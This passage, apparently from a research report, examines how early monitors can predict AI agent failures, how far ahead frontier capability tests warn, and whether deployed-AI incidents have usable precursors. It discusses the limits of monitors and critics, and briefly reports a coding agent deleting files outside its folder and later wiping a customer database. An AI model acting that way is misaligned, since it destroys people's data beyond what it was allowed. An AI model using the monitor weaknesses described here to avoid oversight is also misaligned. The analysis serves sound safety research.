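The test covered 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models. One predictor used only the agent's behavior in its first few turns, such as how often it repeated itself or met an error. Another scored each run by the same model's failure rate on its other attempts at the task.

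| Information used | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate of other attempts | 80,036 | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The predictor that used no data from the run had by far the highest pooled AUROC, but it could not distinguish between attempts at the same task. It is hard to use because it requires the results of earlier attempts at that task. A predictor that used only the task description and the name of the software project had a pooled AUROC of 0.598.

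Within-task accuracy rose as runs went on, in line with the near-event pattern. More than half of the runs had ended by turn 20, so the loss of shorter runs from the sample might explain some of the increase. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues checked this up to turn 10 by following only the runs that lasted that long. The within-task AUROC for this fixed group still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

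The pattern did not appear in 67,074 coding runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. Within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20, while pooled AUROC was about 0.66. In a third collection, which covered 17 models, the failures of stronger models were generally harder to predict. Within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differed in other ways too, so ability may not be the cause. If ability is the cause, a monitor that works on today's agents may do worse on their successors.

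*Last Step Matters* pools its AUROCs across questions, so both the weak result halfway through and the strong one on completion may partly reflect how difficult the questions were. Each model attempted each question eight times, so AUROC could also be calculated within each question where some of a model's attempts succeeded and others failed.

### An agent's progress is unknown

The curve in *Last Step Matters* depends on the percentage of the run completed, which nobody knows while the agent is working. An agent on step 20 is halfway through if it finishes at step 40, but only a quarter of the way through if it continues to step 80. The evaluator has to count back from the end of the run, as the Russian researchers did from death when they grouped severity scores by days remaining.

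The percentage can also leak information about the outcome. If failed runs tend to last longer, the 25% mark comes later in them, so the monitor has more steps to examine. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this effect on Automata, a published method that summarises an agent's actions as a sequence of states. Its AUROC was 0.630 at 25% of the run, but 0.566 at a fixed turn that gave it about the same amount of information on average. The run's final length alone, which a live monitor can't know, had an AUROC of 0.614.

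If *Last Step Matters* has a similar leak, stated confidence is probably even less useful partway through a run than the paper's figures suggest. The finding that early signals are weak would still hold, but the encouraging result for coding tasks might not, because that result uses the same scale and also pools different tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found little within-task signal early in coding runs when they used fixed turns.

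A monitor can detect the end of a run, because the agent submits its answer. But it can't detect when a run is 90% complete, so a finding that accuracy improves after that point doesn't help anyone schedule a check. An evaluation of a live monitor would have to report accuracy after a fixed number of steps, such as 5, 10 and 20, and include the runs that ended before each point.

### Evidence for earlier warnings

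In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report accurate predictions of failure from an agent's first few steps. They trained simple statistical models, called probes, to make these predictions from the internal activity of three small AI models, with up to 7 billion parameters. They tested them in WebShop, the simulated online shop, and in TextCraft, where an agent follows recipes to make an object.

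In TextCraft, the probes had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 for two of the models after the first round of interaction. A simpler monitor that used only observable behaviour was barely better than guessing at that point and took three or four rounds to become informative. By then, more than a third of the runs had finished. Results in WebShop were less consistent. The probe's AUROC for one model rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third, but for another model it was close to chance in the first two rounds.

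Ruan and colleagues used the probes to stop runs early. When they aimed to let 90% of successful runs finish, they cut the text the agents generated by up to 60%. Their stopping rule checks each run up to six times, and each check could stop a good run by mistake. If two checks each let 98% of successful runs continue, between 96% and 98% will survive both, depending on whether the checks make mistakes on the same runs. Ruan and colleagues therefore gave each check its own limit on mistakes, but chose the limits together so that the share of successful runs surviving every check would meet the overall target.

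These results are much better than those for stated confidence, but Ruan and colleagues do not report within-task AUROC, even though they ran each task four or eight times and so had repeated attempts to compare. They tested the probes on tasks that were not in the training data, so a probe could not rely on memorising which tasks fail, but it could still recognise that an unfamiliar task looks hard.

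Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested that possibility with two larger coding models, each of which had attempted 500 tasks ten times. Over the first ten turns, probes on the models' internal activity had average within-task AUROCs of only 0.509 and 0.513. For one model, the data made a true value of 0.554 or higher unlikely. A baseline using only the length of the text so far and the number of turns had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe.

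This doesn't disprove Ruan and colleagues' findings. Their models were smaller and their tasks were different, and a small model that has misunderstood a recipe may show it immediately. The savings are also real even if the probes detect only task difficulty, because abandoning hard tasks saves computing time. But in that case, the developer might identify those tasks before the run starts, and the 10% of successful runs that are lost would probably come mostly from the hardest tasks.

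Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, found another early signal. They gave agents questions that required several searches and replaced some of the search results with misleading ones. After the first search, a predictor used features such as the length of the agent's reasoning and how many words the question shared with the result to predict whether the agent would fail. Its AUROC was 0.80 for one model and 0.85 for another.

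The researchers ran the same questions with accurate and with misleading search results, but they did not compare repeated runs of a question under the same conditions. The predictor could therefore do well by recognising bad search results. Its AUROC fell to 0.75 and 0.76 when they removed the condition with the most obviously irrelevant results. Recognising bad results could still be useful, since a company would want to know that its agent was reading the wrong pages. But the experiment doesn't show that you can predict from the first step which of two agents with the same information will fail.

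In another condition, only the first search result was misleading, and the AUROC was 0.516, almost the same as guessing. The agents often recovered once they received good information, much as the research agents in *Last Step Matters* did by switching paths. A bad first step is a reliable warning only if its cause continues.

### When stopping a run pays

An imperfect monitor can still be worth using. Stopping a run early saves the rest of its computing time if the run would have failed, but if it would have succeeded, the company loses a solution and the computing time already used.

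Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated how accurate a monitor would have to be by replaying recorded runs under a fixed computing budget and counting the tasks solved. A policy that used another model's record to choose which tasks to attempt did well. Adding a real monitor that could stop runs after five turns lowered the total by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks out of 250, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

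The researchers then simulated better monitors. Stopping runs became worthwhile at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), and about 0.93 with 5 million. Real monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 at that stage. In the runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, even a perfect monitor made no difference at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens.

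These thresholds are for saving computing time. They don't apply to an agent that might delete a database, because preventing one deletion could be worth many unnecessary stops. Even then, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.52 isn't useful, because it stops good and bad runs almost at random.

A monitor can intervene without stopping the agent, but accurate predictions don't guarantee that its interventions will help. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite work by Vasudev and colleagues on a critic, a model that judges another agent's progress. The critic predicted failures well on recorded runs, but its interventions could lower the success rate by disrupting runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

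A critic that predicts failures accurately can still reduce the number of successful runs. Suppose 800 of 1,000 runs would succeed without help. A critic flags 180 of the 200 failing runs and 80 of the 800 successful ones, which is 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Its advice turns one in six of the flagged failures, or 30 runs, into successes, but causes half of the flagged successes, or 40 runs, to fail. The number of successes falls from 800 to 790. An evaluation on recorded runs wouldn't show this loss, because the critic's advice can't change a run that is already over.

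Intervention can work when there is more evidence. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also describe FailFast–RestartSmart, a method that restarts coding runs it predicts will fail. It reduced token use by 15% to 20% while wrongly flagging 5% of successful runs. The method raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, and its training uses signs of progress on software tests as well as the final result. Its success fits the finding that within-task accuracy improves later in a run, and the monitor still has time to act before the run ends.

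### Choosing an earlier event

A wrong answer may result from a mistake the agent made much earlier. If an agent misreads a date on step 5 and submits its answer on step 40, an alarm on step 6 comes 34 steps before the answer but one step after the mistake. Whether the monitor is accurate "near the event" depends on whether the evaluator treats the mistake or the answer as the event.

In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied 2,183 runs by agents that used websites. They labelled the steps of a failed run "on track" until the first critical error that the agent never corrected. Labelling every step by the run's final outcome would have marked sensible early steps as signs of failure. Their monitor used visible behaviour, such as repeated actions and page errors, and checked whether the agent made consistent decisions when asked several times.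 Its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.85, depending on the model and the benchmark.

Those figures don't measure how well the monitor predicts a failed answer, because many of the positive cases are steps taken after the error. The labels also require hindsight, since a mistake counts only if the agent fails to correct it later. The monitor therefore has to judge both whether there is an error and whether it will last. The researchers used another AI model to find the critical errors, and its choice was within one step of a human's in 80% of the 150 runs they checked.

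*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have let the run succeed. At each step, its monitor reads the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm that identifies the error and the agent responsible. The title refers to early failure prediction, but a correct alarm both detects a mistake that has already happened and predicts that the run will fail, just as an earthquake alert detects the earthquake and predicts the shaking.

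Their 7-billion-parameter monitor located errors more accurately than much larger general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers had planted some of the errors in successful runs, and these may be easier to find than natural ones. But the approach could suit an agent whose mistakes take time to cause harm. A monitor that detects a wrong file path as soon as the agent writes it may leave enough time to prevent the deletion, even if it could not have predicted the mistake.

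### Failures at the beginning

In a research task, the agent gives its answer at the end, so being near the event also means being near the end of the run. That is not true of every kind of failure. Statisticians describe how the risk changes over time with the hazard rate, which is the chance that the event happens at a given step if it hasn't happened already. In the formulas, T is the step at which the event happens:

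Hazard at step t = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

Chance of no event up to step t = (1 − hazard at step 1) × (1 − hazard at step 2) × … × (1 − hazard at step t)

A falling number of failures at each step doesn't prove that the hazard is falling, because fewer runs are left to fail. If 1,000 runs have a constant hazard of 5% per step, 50 will fail at the first step but only about 19 at the twentieth, when just 377 runs will still be going.

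*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) used this approach to study conversations in which a user tries to talk a model out of a correct answer. Nine models received up to eight follow-up messages, such as emotional appeals and claims that experts disagreed. The event was the first wrong answer. Li and colleagues describe the risk as accelerating while the pressure continues, which fits the idea that danger builds towards the end. However, they included only conversations that began with a correct answer, so their data leave out the earliest failures.

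They also built a monitor that estimated the chance of a wrong answer within the next two turns. On 140 test conversations, it raised an alarm before 76% of the failures, with a median lead time of two turns. It also raised an alarm in 19% of the conversations that didn't fail. About 87% of the conversations it flagged did fail, but that share was high partly because 63% of the test conversations failed. If only 5% had failed, and the monitor had flagged the same shares of failing and non-failing conversations, just 17% of the flagged conversations would have been failures.

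*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) found the opposite pattern in a version of the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment on self-control. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the run and counted as a failure, or keep waiting for a larger one. On average across the experimental conditions, 17.6% of the agents failed, including 6.2% at the first step, so more than a third of all failures happened immediately. Over the other 19 steps, the chance that an agent still waiting would fail averaged about 0.7% per step.

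The timing of failures depended on the model. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low and nearly constant hazard. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1, the hazard peaked sharply at the start, while for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small it peaked once early and again late. The task was artificial, and some of the instructions pushed agents towards failure, for example by telling them to act like a child. The results can't be used to estimate how often working agents abandon their instructions, but they show that risk doesn't have to build up over a run.

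If a model is most likely to fail early in a run, a monitor that needs ten steps to become accurate will miss many of the failures. Its accuracy late in the run will be measured only on agents that have already passed their point of highest risk. To measure its accuracy near the early failures, an evaluator would have to test it before the agent takes its first action, when only the model, the task and the instructions are known.

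## How far ahead capability tests give warning

Before an agent acts, most of the evidence about what it might do comes from tests of the underlying model. If a test detects a dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack, only after the model has it, the developer has to build safeguards while the danger exists. Developers therefore try to design tests that give warning when a model is close to the dangerous level but hasn't reached it.

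### Early-warning evaluations

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, defines a critical capability level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody added safeguards. One level was the ability to fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on organisations with limited security. Another was the ability to greatly accelerate AI research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress.

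An early-warning evaluation measures how close a model is to one of these levels. The alert threshold is the result at which Google concludes that a model may reach the level before the next round of tests. Suppose Google considers a model dangerous once it can solve 18 of 20 difficult hacking tasks, and each new model typically solves up to five more than the last. Google could then set the alert threshold at 13, because the successor to a model that solves 13 might solve 18.

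The alert therefore covers only the time until the next test. If a model sets off the alert but is still below the critical level at the next test, the alert counts as a false alarm by that standard, even if a successor reaches the level a year later.

Google also tries to test each model at its strongest, with extra tools and computing power, because people may later build more capable systems around it. This gives a little more advance warning, since a test of the model alone could miss an ability that appears months after release, when somebody connects the model to better software.

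### When developers run the tests

In 2024, Google aimed to test its models for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute combines model size, the amount of training data, improvements in algorithms and computing power into one measure. Google roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, can add abilities without another large training run.

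Google also specified a safety buffer. It wanted tests that would set off the alert while a model was still more than a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from the critical level. If the alert went off before the safeguards were ready, Google would pause further development or deployment, or take other steps such as running more precise tests.

Google dropped the fixed numbers in version 2, from February 2025, and said only that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in ability. Version 3 followed in September 2025. In an update to their announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain that version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" in April 2026 to help Google spot less extreme risks sooner.

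Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. For later versions, it checks after each round of post-training whether the model's abilities have risen materially, and repeats the full assessment if the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe. Google may also test more often, or move an alert threshold, if progress is so fast that the safety buffer is no longer adequate.

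This is more flexible than a fixed schedule, and it avoids tests of models that have barely changed. But outsiders can no longer calculate how much warning the tests should give, because neither the interval nor the buffer has a numerical value. The tracked levels only partly make up for this, because they cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, AI research, and misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend), but not cyberattacks.

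For AI research, Google may also look at how much its own models are speeding up its work. That information arrives continuously, so the company can notice a change between scheduled tests.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets deadlines for publishing risk assessments rather than a schedule for tests. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, the deadline is 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. By then, employees may have been using the model for weeks.

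OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "tracked" categories of dangerous ability. In announcing that version, OpenAI described two thresholds. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could create new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards once a model reaches High. In practice, it starts testing before a model is ready for release, as it did with the model discussed below, which it tested during development.

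None of the three policies guarantees a particular amount of warning. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found a similar lack of detail when they scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do. They scored earlier versions of these policies, but Google's test schedule has since become less specific.

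### What happened after the warnings

To measure how early such tests give warning, an evaluator needs the date of each warning and the date a model reached the level. The table lists warnings from three developers.

| Developer and risk | Warning | Later judgement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cyberattacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert before September 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached the level | No crossing so far |
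| Google, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the alert in 2025 | Google at first could not rule out that the same model had reached the level, then decided it had not | None, then withdrawn |
| OpenAI, biology (High) | Models were approaching the level in June 2025 | OpenAI's August 2026 post gives no date for a crossing | Unknown |
| OpenAI, cyberattacks (Critical) | The August 2026 post mentions no earlier notice | OpenAI could not rule out the level for Astra in August 2026 | None |
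| Anthropic, automated AI research | "May imminently meet" the threshold, public by 8 November 2026 | "Have met" the threshold, 10 November 2026 | At least two days |

The Google entries come mainly from the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of hacking tests, but it completed none of the 13 challenges in a newer set from start to finish. Google concluded that the model met the alert threshold but did not reach the critical level. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' policies, the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports the same result.

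By its own definition, the cyber alert has been wrong more than once. Each time, it signalled that a model might reach the critical level before the next assessment, and the next assessment found that none had. Such false alarms may be acceptable when an alert has a deliberate safety buffer, especially as Google responded by deploying safeguards rather than halting its work. But when the alert stays on from one model to the next, staff can no longer use it to judge whether the danger is two months or two years away. The older set of challenges had also become too easy to distinguish between strong models.

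The weapons alert had the opposite problem. It gave no warning time, because it came from the same model that Google thought might already have reached the critical level. Further analysis showed that the model was below that level. Google later revised its framework to focus more directly on real-world harm, and Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the alert under the new rules. That result is partly due to the new definition, so it doesn't show that the later model was less capable.

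OpenAI's announcement about Astra was equally sudden. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that OpenAI had concluded the night before, based on tests over the previous few days and expert opinion, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, at High. That rating gave some warning, but it came with no estimate of when a model might reach Critical.

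A forecast can itself be enough to meet a risk threshold. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress, and the company can declare it met if it observes or expects that doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. In the earlier version, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the amendment of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on expectations of future models rather than observations of current ones. The day before, Anthropic had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluding with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold.

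The warning came at least two days ahead if the event is Anthropic's declaration. If the event is instead a model that actually doubles the pace of progress, the declaration is the warning, and its lead time is not yet known. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its policy.

There are far too few cases to estimate accuracy at different horizons. Only the Anthropic row has dates for both a warning and a crossing, and that crossing was a forecast. Even if confirmed crossings had followed three out of three warnings, the 95% confidence interval for the positive predictive value would be 29% to 100%. Sensitivity is even harder to estimate, because a developer that misses a dangerous ability may not know there was anything to record.

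More cases will help only if developers keep their definitions stable. Under version 3.1, Google can respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This is a reasonable way to fix an alarm that goes off too early, but an evaluator measuring accuracy would need results under both the old and new thresholds.

### Predicting an ability before training the model

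An alert threshold relies on an assumption about how quickly scores will rise. Researchers have tried to replace this assumption by predicting a larger model's scores before anyone trains it.

Small models often do no better than guessing at a task, and improvement begins only at some larger scale, so a developer who tests the small models may see no sign of it. Snell and colleagues (2024) partly solved this problem by fine-tuning small models on examples of the task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. They measured how the amount of fine-tuning data shifted that point and used the results to estimate when the ability would appear in models without the extra training. Their predictions reached models trained with up to about four times as much compute.

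The method was tested on standard benchmarks, in subjects such as school mathematics, rather than on dangerous abilities. A hacking campaign or a laboratory procedure requires many different skills, and suitable examples for fine-tuning may be harder to collect. A method that works for gradual improvement also may not work for sudden improvement. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists the possibility that relevant abilities will change suddenly with scale as one limitation of its misalignment assessment.

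Broader forecasts don't fill the gap. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed attempts to predict when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. They found that trends in computing power and scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's scale and its performance, have real predictive value. But the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes for anyone to check how reliable its methods are. Between one survey of experts and the next, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved by 13 years, to 2047. Forecasts that can shift so far are little use to a company deciding whether to test in March or in June.

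Sarma and colleagues recommend watching several indicators in real time and deciding in advance which observations should prompt a reassessment, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own. They warn that annual assessments will be too slow if highly capable systems arrive in the late 2020s, so they use forecasting as a reason to test more often rather than as a substitute for testing.

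### The timing rule

A test gives enough warning if it meets this condition:

Warning distance > test interval + response time

The warning distance is the time from when models first come close enough to set off the alert to when they reach the critical level. The full interval between tests counts because a model could come that close the day after a test, and nobody would find out until the next one.

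A developer who measures its look-ahead in compute has to convert it into time:

Warning distance in months = 12 × log(look-ahead multiple) ÷ log(growth in effective compute per year)

Suppose a test can detect a dangerous ability when models are a fourfold increase in effective compute away from it, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. The test can then give about 7.2 months of warning (12 × log 4 ÷ log 10). If the developer tests every three months, it can count on only 4.2 months to respond.

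Suppose the developer in the example runs its tests on 1 January and finds nothing. On 2 January, its models become capable enough to trigger the alert. The next tests, on 1 April, trigger it, and the models reach the critical level around 8 August. The developer therefore has just over four months to decide what to do and put the safeguards in place.

This is the worst case. If models are equally likely to come within range at any point between two tests, the average wait is half the interval, or a month and a half, which leaves 5.7 months. But a developer who plans for the average will sometimes run out of time, and a safety buffer is meant to cover those cases.

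By this rule, Google's 2024 figures could have left no warning time, because the look-ahead and the maximum growth between tests were both sixfold. A model slightly more than sixfold below the critical level might not set off the alert, and after sixfold growth, its successor would be almost at that level by the next test. Google could have avoided this by setting the alert earlier or testing more often. With tenfold growth a year, testing every three months would have left 6.3 months of warning.

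The result depends heavily on the growth rate. In an example from Anthropic's policy, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the rate of progress means it grows 81-fold a year. The table applies the rule to both rates and two others, with tests every three months.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Fourfold look-ahead: warning distance | Left for the response | Sixfold look-ahead: warning distance | Left for the response |
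|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 12.0 months | 9.0 months | 15.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 9.8 months | 6.8 months |
| 10-fold | 7.2 months | 4.2 months | 9.3 months | 6.3 months |
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 0.8 months | 4.9 months | 1.9 months |

When the pace of AI progress doubles, the warning distance halves, but the time left to respond falls by much more because the test interval stays the same. With a fourfold look-ahead, the response time drops from 4.6 months to about three and a half weeks. A schedule that was safe last year can become unsafe without any change in the tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in September that AI progress had sped up sharply since about that summer.

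The formula also assumes that compute grows smoothly, but developers release models in steps. If a new model uses ten times the effective compute of the last one, a fourfold look-ahead can fail to give any warning, because the old model is too far below the critical level to trigger the alert and the new one is already past it. The developer would have to test partly trained versions as well, or find a method that gives warning more than tenfold ahead.

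### How long a response takes

Some responses are fast. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a monitoring system for models in training. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

Making research computers secure enough for a more dangerous model takes longer. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Eleven days after the announcement about Astra, the security work was still unfinished. The largest planned training run was on hold, as were a significant number of research tasks that engineers had yet to move to more secure systems. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both Astra and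 an earlier incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, so the delay was not only a response to the test result.

Google's current policy could add to its response time. Because the company can't always anticipate which safeguards a more advanced model will need, it may choose them only when a model reaches a tracked or critical level. If designing the safeguards takes two months, Google could waste much of the warning time by using an alert only to start an investigation.

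Anthropic instead postponed its next model. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that training would be delayed by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). According to a passage from the announcement reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and runs from November to January. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei might extend it if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January (CyberScoop, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

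If the whole response took six weeks (about 1.4 months), it would fit easily into the 4.2 months in the main example, but not into the 0.8 months that remain if effective compute grows 81-fold a year. The comparison is rough because Anthropic chose the six-week delay and has not shown that its safeguards will be ready when it ends.

Unlike other responses, a delay also moves the event, though how far depends on which event matters. Anthropic's next model will arrive about six weeks later than planned, so the company gains roughly six weeks to protect that model from theft. But the rest of its research continues, and what the researchers learn in the meantime can go into later models, so those may be delayed by less.

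The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, modeled how the six-week delay would affect dangerous abilities in general. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones them by a median of only two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. On that estimate, each week of delay adds half a day of warning or less. The estimate comes from a simulation of future research, not an observed slowdown, so it is much less certain than the length of the delay.

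Waiting periods may be more effective. They would require a company that has finished training a new model to wait before using it for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei suggests a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, repeated for every model, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model from Lifland's group to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126.

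In both analyses, the delay to the more distant milestones is longer than the wait itself, because the waits for successive models add up. Gould and Bostock still consider the effect small, since researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. The wait also gives a developer time to test a model and act on the results before the model begins to help build its successor, a benefit these figures leave out, though fourteen days would be too short for a response that takes six weeks.

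People who want slower progress disagree about whether capability tests should control the pace. Amodei wants the law to block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research. Thresholds work only if the tests give enough warning. A cap could lengthen the warning from every test by slowing growth. In the example with a fourfold look-ahead, cutting growth from tenfold to fourfold a year would extend the warning from 7.2 months to 12. But a cap would also restrict harmless research, even when no model was near a dangerous level.

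Like an "if-then" commitment, either rule would reduce the time companies spend deciding whether to slow down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September 2026 that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

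## Whether incidents with deployed AI systems have usable precursors

A capability test can show that a model can break into a computer, but not whether it will do so next week. To anticipate incidents, companies have to look for precursors, such as the blocked deletions in the earlier example, where a coding agent later wiped a customer database. A precursor is useful only if incidents follow it often enough, and current records rarely show how often they do.

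### Incidents, hazards and near misses

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the definitions of AI incidents and hazards from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An AI incident is an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

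Wei and Heim (2025) use the same words differently in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They define a hazard as a condition of the system, and an incident as an event that caused harm or could have. An incident that caused no harm is a near miss. By these definitions, the coding agent's tendency to delete files outside its folder is a hazard, and each blocked deletion is a near miss and therefore an incident. By the OECD's definitions, the blocked deletions are only hazards, and the first incident is the loss of the database.

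Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Experts who met in London that December still disagreed, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*. Definitions that require proven harm leave out near misses and other early signs, while broader ones can produce too many reports to use.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 usually require a report only after harm. Under the Californian law, even the unauthorised copying of a model's parameters is reportable only if it results in death, injury or property damage. Official records built on these rules will therefore contain few precursors that did not lead to harm.

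### Why quiet weeks matter

Those missing cases are essential for measuring accuracy. Suppose a company sees a certain sign before 80% of its incidents and in 2% of ordinary weeks, and that one week in 10,000 leads to an incident. Over a million weeks, the numbers would look like this:

| | Sign | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks that lead to an incident | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Ordinary weeks | 19,998 | 979,902 | 999,900 |

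The sign appears in 20,078 weeks, and an incident follows in 80 of them, or about 0.4%. Someone who reads all 100 incident reports will see that the sign came before 80 of the incidents but won't see the 19,998 false alarms.

The sign can still be useful with a positive predictive value of 0.4%, because it raises the chance of an incident 40-fold, from 0.01%. That could justify spending ten minutes checking the logs, but probably not shutting down a product. If one week in 100 led to an incident, as might happen in a risky experiment, the same sign would precede an incident 29% of the time.

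The company can estimate this from a modest sample of ordinary weeks, without examining a million. If it checked 500 chosen at random and found the sign in 10, it could be fairly confident that the true rate was between 1% and 4%. With the same incident rate, the positive predictive value would be between about 0.2% and 0.8%. The company would learn more about false alarms from this sample than from any number of additional incident reports.

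### The prosecutor's fallacy

People who confuse the share of incidents that had the sign (80%) with the share of signs that led to an incident (0.4%) commit what lawyers and statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) explain the term with a Californian trial in which an expert witness put the chance that a randomly selected person would match the offender's description at less than one in 12 million. The chance that a person who does match is innocent is a different figure, because in a large population somebody else may match too. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968.

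Boettiger and Hastings found a related mistake in research on tipping points, such as the collapse of a fish population. A population under growing pressure recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Its size should therefore vary more before a collapse, and each measurement should resemble the previous one more closely. Researchers had tested these two signs on historical collapses. But a population can also collapse by chance, without the growing pressure that the signs are meant to reveal.

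Boettiger and Hastings tested that case by simulating populations in constant conditions, where chance alone drove 266 of them to collapse. They then looked for rising trends in the two signs in the data from just before each collapse. Many of the populations that collapsed showed much stronger trends than otherwise identical ones that survived, although conditions had not deteriorated in either group.

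The collapse itself produced the trends. A population that dies out by chance has to suffer a quick run of losses first, and the measurements from that run are unusually low and similar to one another. Counting back from the event guarantees that the data include such a run.

Every one of these populations collapsed, but Boettiger and Hastings argue that this doesn't show the signs worked. When the forecast was made, a collapse was still unlikely, because most populations that drift downwards recover. A manager who responded to every such drift would mostly respond to false alarms. In a follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), they accept that collapses due purely to chance may never be predictable.

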